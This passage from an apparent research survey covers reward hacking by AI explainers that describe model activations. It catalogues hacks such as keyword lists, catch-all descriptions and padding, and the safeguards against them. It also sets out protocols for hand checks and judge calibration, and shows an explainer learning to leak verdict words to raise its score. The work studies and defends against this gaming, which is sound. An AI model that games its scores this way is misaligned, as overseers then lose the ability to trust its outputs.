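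The Flow-NLA method gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" earns a reward because it identifies the original as "right". The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels. Flow-NLA keeps the warm start and KL penalty.

| Model | Unsupported claims: squared error | Unsupported claims: Flow-NLA | Writing defects: squared error | Writing defects: Flow-NLA |
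|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

An outside reader classified the source texts about equally well from both kinds of description, with differences of less than 1 point. Results were more mixed for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, with a drop of 4 points on Apertus. Lek and colleagues caution that differences in how they ran the models limit how much they can attribute to the reward alone. Most claims were still unsupported, which is to be expected because the new reward doesn't check claims against the source either.

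### Hacks and safeguards

The table also includes the safeguards from earlier sections because most of the safeguards above do not address keyword lists or catch-all descriptions. The last column gives the setup the evidence comes from.

| Hack | What suppresses it | What leaves it or makes it worse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | Warm start, KL penalty, fluency term | Reconstruction reward alone | Early NLA runs; image captions |
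| Keyword lists | Scoring on unseen triggers; subtracting a string match; KL penalty if the reference model rarely writes lists | Warm start on descriptions selected by simulation score; fluency term | Worked examples, no training run |
| Descriptions built around a few strong triggers | Adding an output score | Rewarding the highest activation; harder selection | Preference training on one layer, for the problem only |
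| Catch-all descriptions | Close negatives | Penalising false claims throughout training | Metric tests for the remedy; NLA on Qwen3-8B for the problem |
| Padding | Length penalty or tight cap | KL penalty towards a wordy reference model | NLAs on small Qwen models |
| Copied input | Giving the reconstructor the last tokens | Exact string matching; very high length penalties | Remedy untested |
| False claims | Fact matching, a judge in the final steps, denoising reward | Warm start, KL penalty, fluency term | NLAs on five open models |

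## Checking descriptions by hand

All the safeguards so far use a model, a program or a formula to check descriptions. Unlike the simulation score, a manual check can establish whether a description states a rule and whether that rule sorts texts that weren't used to write or score the description.

A description can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The list for the "ab" neuron predicted activations well, but readers had to work out the rule themselves. "Days of the week" states a clear rule, but the neuron it described didn't activate on Thursday. A reader can catch the first fault by reading the description carefully, but has to check the neuron on new texts to find the second.

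Two SAEExplainer descriptions printed by He and colleagues show how a rater can check whether a description is specific enough to test. The first describes a feature as responding to words about taming or domesticating, and adds examples such as "tame" and "taming". Without the examples, the description still contains a rule, from which a rater can predict that "housebroken" could activate the feature. The second names Wi-Fi and related configuration terms, gives six examples including "network", and ends with "etc." If two raters disagree about whether "Bluetooth" fits, the wording is too loose to test.

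### A protocol for spot checks

One person prepares the material and another rates it.

1. Draw one sample at random from all the features, and another from the features whose scores rose most during training. Report the two separately, because only the random sample can estimate how common degenerate descriptions are.
2. Add descriptions of the same features from before training. Remove the method, the score and the feature number, and shuffle everything.
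3. Show the rater one description and ask for its rule in the rater's own words, without the examples. The rater also notes whether the description states the rule or the rater had to infer it.
4. Show two new texts and ask which one activates the feature. The activating text contains a trigger that the description doesn't mention, and the other text is a close negative that no earlier test has used.
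5. Accept "the description doesn't decide" as an answer, and count it as a failure to sort the pair.
6. Use six pairs for each description, and reveal the methods and scores only when all the ratings are in.

The third step matters because people are good at completing lists. A rater who reads "Nile, Thames, Danube, Rhine" will infer that the rule is rivers, though the list doesn't state it, and correctly pick a text about the Vychegda over one about Lake Geneva. The same habit would mislead the rater about a feature that responds only to Tokyo, NYC and Paris, because the list suggests cities in general. Even a large corpus contains no unlisted triggers for such a feature, so the preparer should use a text about a listed city as the positive and one about Lagos as the negative.

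The sample of large gains covers the features where a hack would have raised the score most. For one feature in SAEExplainer, generation accuracy rose from 0 to 1 over training. Its description began as "references to naval ships and their specifications" and grew to cover shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, with details of cancellations and fates. Each addition could be a real trigger or a guess that happened to survive training. Testing the feature on a text about the commissioning of a French frigate would help show whether "Royal Navy" belongs in the description.

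Six pairs are enough to judge most descriptions individually. Suppose a description passes if the rater sorts at least five pairs correctly. A worthless description leaves the rater guessing, so it passes 11% of the time (7/64). If a good description lets the rater sort 90% of pairs correctly, it passes 89% of the time. If the rater retests every failure on six new pairs, about 1% of good descriptions and 79% of worthless ones fail both times.

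As with close negatives, the preparer has to run the activating texts through the model under study, even when they obviously fit the description. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model a feature's activating texts, asked for similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high automatic interpretability scores, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. A feature can therefore fail to activate on a text that anyone would expect to activate it. When that happens, the description is too broad for the feature, even if it names the most natural concept.

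Their human check also shows a good way to test raters. Raters saw several activating texts and one new text, and judged how closely the new one resembled the others. Of the 102 new texts, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 were real activating texts, and 16 came from unrelated features. The raters didn't know which was which. They called 96% of the real activating texts indistinguishable or closely related, and none of the unrelated ones, which gives some reason to trust their verdicts on the other 62. They found 79% of those indistinguishable from activating text. A spot check can similarly include a few descriptions of artificial features, some correct and some deliberately turned into lists or catch-all phrases. If a rater accepts the planted lists as correct, that rater needs better instructions.

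Checking only the highest-scoring descriptions defeats the purpose, because the result doesn't show much about the rest. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts predicted whether features would activate on 30 passages, and their averaged answers were right on 27. However, the researchers had drawn the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. In all three errors, the experts predicted that a feature would not activate on a passage when it did. Either descriptions that leave out triggers or cautious experts would produce that pattern.

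An NLA's descriptions often quote the end of the input, so a rater could pick the right text just by matching the quotation. Testing an NLA therefore requires different pairs. The rater can choose between two texts that end in the same dozen words, only one of which produced the activation.

### SAEExplainer's human evaluation

He and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind on five sets of descriptions. For each feature, an annotator read a description and two texts: a real example that strongly activated the feature, and a text with a similar meaning that did not activate it. The annotator then chose the text they thought more likely to activate the feature.

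Three annotators each evaluated 50 features. The researchers hid the method names, feature numbers, correct answers and question numbers from them, and randomised the order of the features, the questions and the two texts. In the table, Activation Oracles is a model trained to answer arbitrary questions about activations, and the next three rows are for labels from Neuronpedia. Guessing would score 25.

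| Descriptions | Average correct out of 50 | Share correct | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 63.3% | ±7.7 points |
| Neuronpedia, standard | 31.00 | 62.0% | ±7.8 points |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 37.33 | 74.7% | ±7.0 points |
| Neuronpedia, Claude | 40.67 | 81.3% | ±6.2 points |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 87.3% | ±5.3 points |

The last column is not in the paper. It treats the three annotators' answers as 150 independent judgements and uses the usual 95% formula, where s is the share correct:

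margin = 1.96 × sqrt( s(1 − s)/150 )

The margin of error is widest at 50% correct, where it would be 8 points. SAEExplainer's 25-point lead over the standard labels is far too large to be chance. Its lead over Claude's labels is 6 points, or 9 judgements out of 150, which is smaller than the roughly 8-point margin of error on that difference.

If the three annotators judged the same 50 features, their answers aren't independent, because a pair that is hard for one annotator is likely to be hard for the others. If they always agreed, there would effectively be only 50 judgements, and SAEExplainer's margin would grow to 9 points. But testing all the methods on the same features would make comparisons between them more precise. The paper gives neither the agreement between annotators nor the results for individual features, so readers can't work out which effect is larger.

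This design exposes catch-all descriptions quite well, because the wrong text resembles the right one. With the standard labels, annotators did about as well as they would if the labels settled 24% of the pairs and they guessed on the rest.

This check could easily fail to reveal that a description is just a keyword list. The activating text doesn't have to contain a trigger that the description leaves out, and texts with high activation tend to contain the most common triggers. Suppose a list includes the trigger in 70% of the activating texts and none of its words appear in the negatives. The annotator gets those 70% right and guesses half of the rest correctly, for a total of 85%, or 42.5 out of 50. That is within about one point of SAEExplainer's result, and an annotator who works out what the listed words have in common would do better. SAEExplainer's result is good evidence that its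 descriptions help people sort typical texts, but it doesn't show whether they help with unusual ones.

### How many descriptions to check

If 5% of descriptions are degenerate, the chance that n random checks miss all of them is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the rate when the checks find nothing. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n·log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 59 clean checks the rate is probably below 5%, and after 300 it is probably below 1%.

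Both results are for a rater who recognises every degenerate description. The last column gives the figures for a procedure that catches 80% of them, which is about what the two rounds of six pairs achieve.

| True share of degenerate descriptions | Checks needed if the rater catches all | Checks needed if the rater catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 |
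| 1% | 299 | 373 |

Finding one degenerate description doesn't show how common they are. Three out of 59 suggest a rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Checking by hand is still manageable, since six pairs for each of 59 descriptions make 354 judgements, or about three hours at half a minute each.

Paid crowd workers could share the work, but they make more mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured an error rate of about 13% when workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk said whether images contained a concept. At that rate, most yes answers for a rare concept are wrong. If 10 of 1,000 images contain the concept, a worker correctly marks about 9 and wrongly marks about 129. Even when two of three workers mark one of these images, the probability that it contains the concept is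 only about 6%.

Asking workers to choose between two texts avoids most of this problem, because one of the texts is always right. If each worker were wrong on 13% of pairs, a majority vote of three would be right on 95% of them.

Most crowd studies avoid the cost of labelling enough inputs to find rare concepts by showing raters only the inputs with the highest activation. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so it can't show that a description is too broad. In their crowd study, labelling every input for one neuron and one description would have cost about $600. They cut this by a factor of about 30 by using a cheap model to choose informative inputs and correcting for the uneven sampling. Combining the workers' answers by probability instead of by vote reduced the cost by another factor of five.

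### Model judges

A model can process thousands of descriptions in the time a person needs to read fifty. How much to trust its results depends on what it compares and how its makers measured its agreement with people.

Li and colleagues report 81.25% human agreement for their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which rated how similar a new description was to Neuronpedia's label for the same feature. To test the judge, one annotator looked at 100 pairs of descriptions and said which matched the label better, or that they were equally good. The judge agreed with the annotator in 64 cases. The 81.25% figure adds partial credit for near misses, such as when the annotator saw a tie and the judge's scores differed by one step. The two had opposite preferences in only 3 cases.

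The agreement is respectable, but the task was narrow. The judge never saw any activations, so it couldn't detect a wrong label. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, they attributed only about 27% to real mistakes by the explainer. They attributed 43.5% to poor reference labels, 11% to errors by the judge, and the rest to features that almost never activate. For example, one description correctly identified phrases that express contrast, such as "rather than", but scored zero because the reference label was about computational terms.

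The judge's instructions are also lenient towards narrow descriptions. In one example from the instructions, "Shakespeare's plays" gets full marks where the label is "works by Shakespeare". Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of comparison to test their explainer in *SAEVerbalizer*, but warn that a description can agree with a reference and still be wrong. To choose their training labels, they had a judge look at the activating examples as well as the label, and score how coherent the examples were, how specific the label was, and how consistently the examples supported it. This is closer to what a spot check needs, although activating examples alone can't show that a label is too broad.

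A judge can also predict activations on unseen texts, as a human rater would. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini's predictions matched people's answers 97.3% of the time, but their correlation with those answers was only 0.74. Like accuracy, the match rate can be misleading when most texts are inactive. Suppose people mark 50 of 1,000 texts as activating, and a judge also marks 50, of which 36 are the same. The match rate is 97.2%, although the judge missed more than a quarter of the texts that people marked.

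### Calibrating a judge against people

Calibration starts with descriptions that people have already sorted into sound and degenerate. The judge's sensitivity is the share of sound descriptions it passes, and its specificity is the share of degenerate ones it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these to correct the judge's raw result:

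share sound = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and passes 92.25% of descriptions. The corrected share of non-degenerate descriptions is (0.9225 + 0.60 − 1)/0.55 = 0.95, so 5% are degenerate, although the judge rejected 7.75%.

The correction is imprecise when degenerate descriptions are rare. With 200 human labels, 100 of sound descriptions and 100 of degenerate ones, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on that 5%, no matter how many descriptions the judge classifies. Checking 200 random descriptions by hand gives a margin of 3 points. For estimating a low rate, hand-checking would therefore be better than using this judge. The judge is more useful for picking out suspicious descriptions for people to read.

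Training makes the problem worse because it changes the explainer's mistakes. Suppose the explainer learns to write lists that the judge tends to pass. Its degenerate share rises to 30%, and the judge's specificity falls to 0.20. The judge now passes 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 90.5% of descriptions. With the old calibration, the formula estimates the degenerate share at 8%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind, involving answers to exam questions. On biology questions, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 when the judge Mistral Large graded one model's answers and 0.38 when it graded another's. Reusing one model's calibration for the other could give a wrong ranking with high confidence. Fiedler got steadier results from the PPI++ method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. PPI++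 needs new human labels for each model, and each checkpoint of an explainer in training is in effect a new model.

Fresh labels won't reveal faults that both people and the judge overlook, and they are an expensive way to find faults that only the judge overlooks. A judge may well have the same weaknesses as the simulator, including the poor spelling that favours a list of fragments over a rule about letters. In *C²R*, scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, higher than the 0.74 between GPT-5-mini and people. The two comparisons may not measure quite the same thing, but agreement from a second judge in the same model family is clearly weak evidence that the first is right. The judge should come from a different family than the simulator, and evaluations should report its specificity separately for lists, catch-all phrases and padding.

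### A simulator fitted to human decisions

Another option is to train the simulator on what people actually do with an explanation. Shu, Guo and colleagues did this for a different task in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026). People read a short social media post, along with a list of hints that each began with "Look for", and decided whether a person or an AI had written the post.

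Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers trained five small networks to predict these decisions from the internal activations of the language model Qwen 3.6 as it read the post and the hints. They used the average of the five as the simulator and kept it fixed while training the explainer, also based on Qwen 3.6, to write hints that would make the simulated person answer correctly. The reward was 1 plus the logarithm of the predicted probability of a correct answer, with a floor of −5. The researchers added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 and a length penalty of 0.001 per token.

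On posts it had not seen, the simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions, against a ceiling of 72.9%. The ceiling is the accuracy of always predicting the majority answer for each combination of post and hints. It is less informative than it looks, because each combination had only about four decisions and the researchers computed the majority from those same decisions. Even if the four decisions were coin flips, the majority would match 69% of them on average. A simulator that saw only the posts is a better comparison. It reached 60.8%, so the hints evidently had a large effect on what people decided.

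The researchers then tested the trained explainer on 693 new participants, divided among four explainers.

| What the explainer learned from | Estimated accuracy of people |
|---|---|
| Simulator fitted to human decisions | 63.7% |
| Simulator fitted to a language model's decisions | 55.1% |
| Whether the explainer's own verdict was correct | 54.6% |
| A model judge's preferences between explanations | 51.0% |

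The second row shows a risk of using models in place of people. The language model that replaced the volunteers was right 76.4% of the time, so its decisions revealed little about what helps someone who is close to guessing. The judge in the last row had a different bias. Even for posts written by AI, 83.6% of the explanations it preferred pointed to signs of a human author.

Shu and colleagues report no measure of whether the explanations drifted under optimisation, only examples for four posts. These examples are readable and keep to the required format, so they show no sign of a private code, but their vocabulary does seem to have shifted. The hints were not supposed to reveal a verdict, yet for the two AI-written posts the trained explainer pointed to "carefully balanced" disclaimers, "emotionally calibrated" appeals and "smooth" sentences. "Balanced", "calibrated" and "smooth" are all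 on the researchers' list of words that imply an AI author. The other three explainers, trained from the same model, mostly described the emotion and informal speech in those posts.

Such words raise the explainer's score because people follow them. In the original data, people correctly identified 65.3% of AI-written posts when the hints suggested an AI author, and 37.3% when they suggested a human one. The explainer may therefore have learned partly to work out the answer and give it away, much as explanations did in the work of Hase and colleagues. People made better decisions, but they may not have learned what to look for.

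A simulator fitted to raters' choices between texts could serve a feature explainer in the same way. It would at least start from human associations instead of the explainer's. But it would also learn that people complete lists, so it might reward "Nile, Thames, Danube, Rhine" as much as "names of rivers". People would still have to check the result, as they did here.

### Repeating the checks and keeping them out of the reward

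A sensible schedule has a check after the warm start, several during training and one at the end. A single check at the start would miss habits that develop during training, and a single check at the end wouldn't show when they began. The intervals should be short, since reinforcement learning removed the Carthage sentence from an NLA's descriptions within 100 steps and could presumably add a habit as quickly. Following some features through every check shows how their descriptions change, while sampling new random features at each check keeps the estimate of the overall rate unbiased.

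Automatic checks need updating too. Dingeto tried using a frozen probe, a small model that reads facts from activations, to keep those facts readable during training. The probe became outdated as the activations drifted from those it was trained on. A judge calibrated on early descriptions can become outdated in the same way.

The results of the checks should stay out of the reward. If raters' verdicts are rewarded, the explainer learns to write whatever raters pass, including lists that they complete for themselves, and the verdicts are no longer independent evidence. Choosing a checkpoint by its spot-check result also makes that result less independent. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, raters sort 87% of pairs correctly for each, and each check has 150 judgements. The highest of the ten results will be about 4 percentage points too high by chance. A trainer can still respond to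 a bad result by stopping the run, changing the close negatives or cleaning up the warm start. The next check then needs features, texts and, if possible, raters that had no part in that decision.
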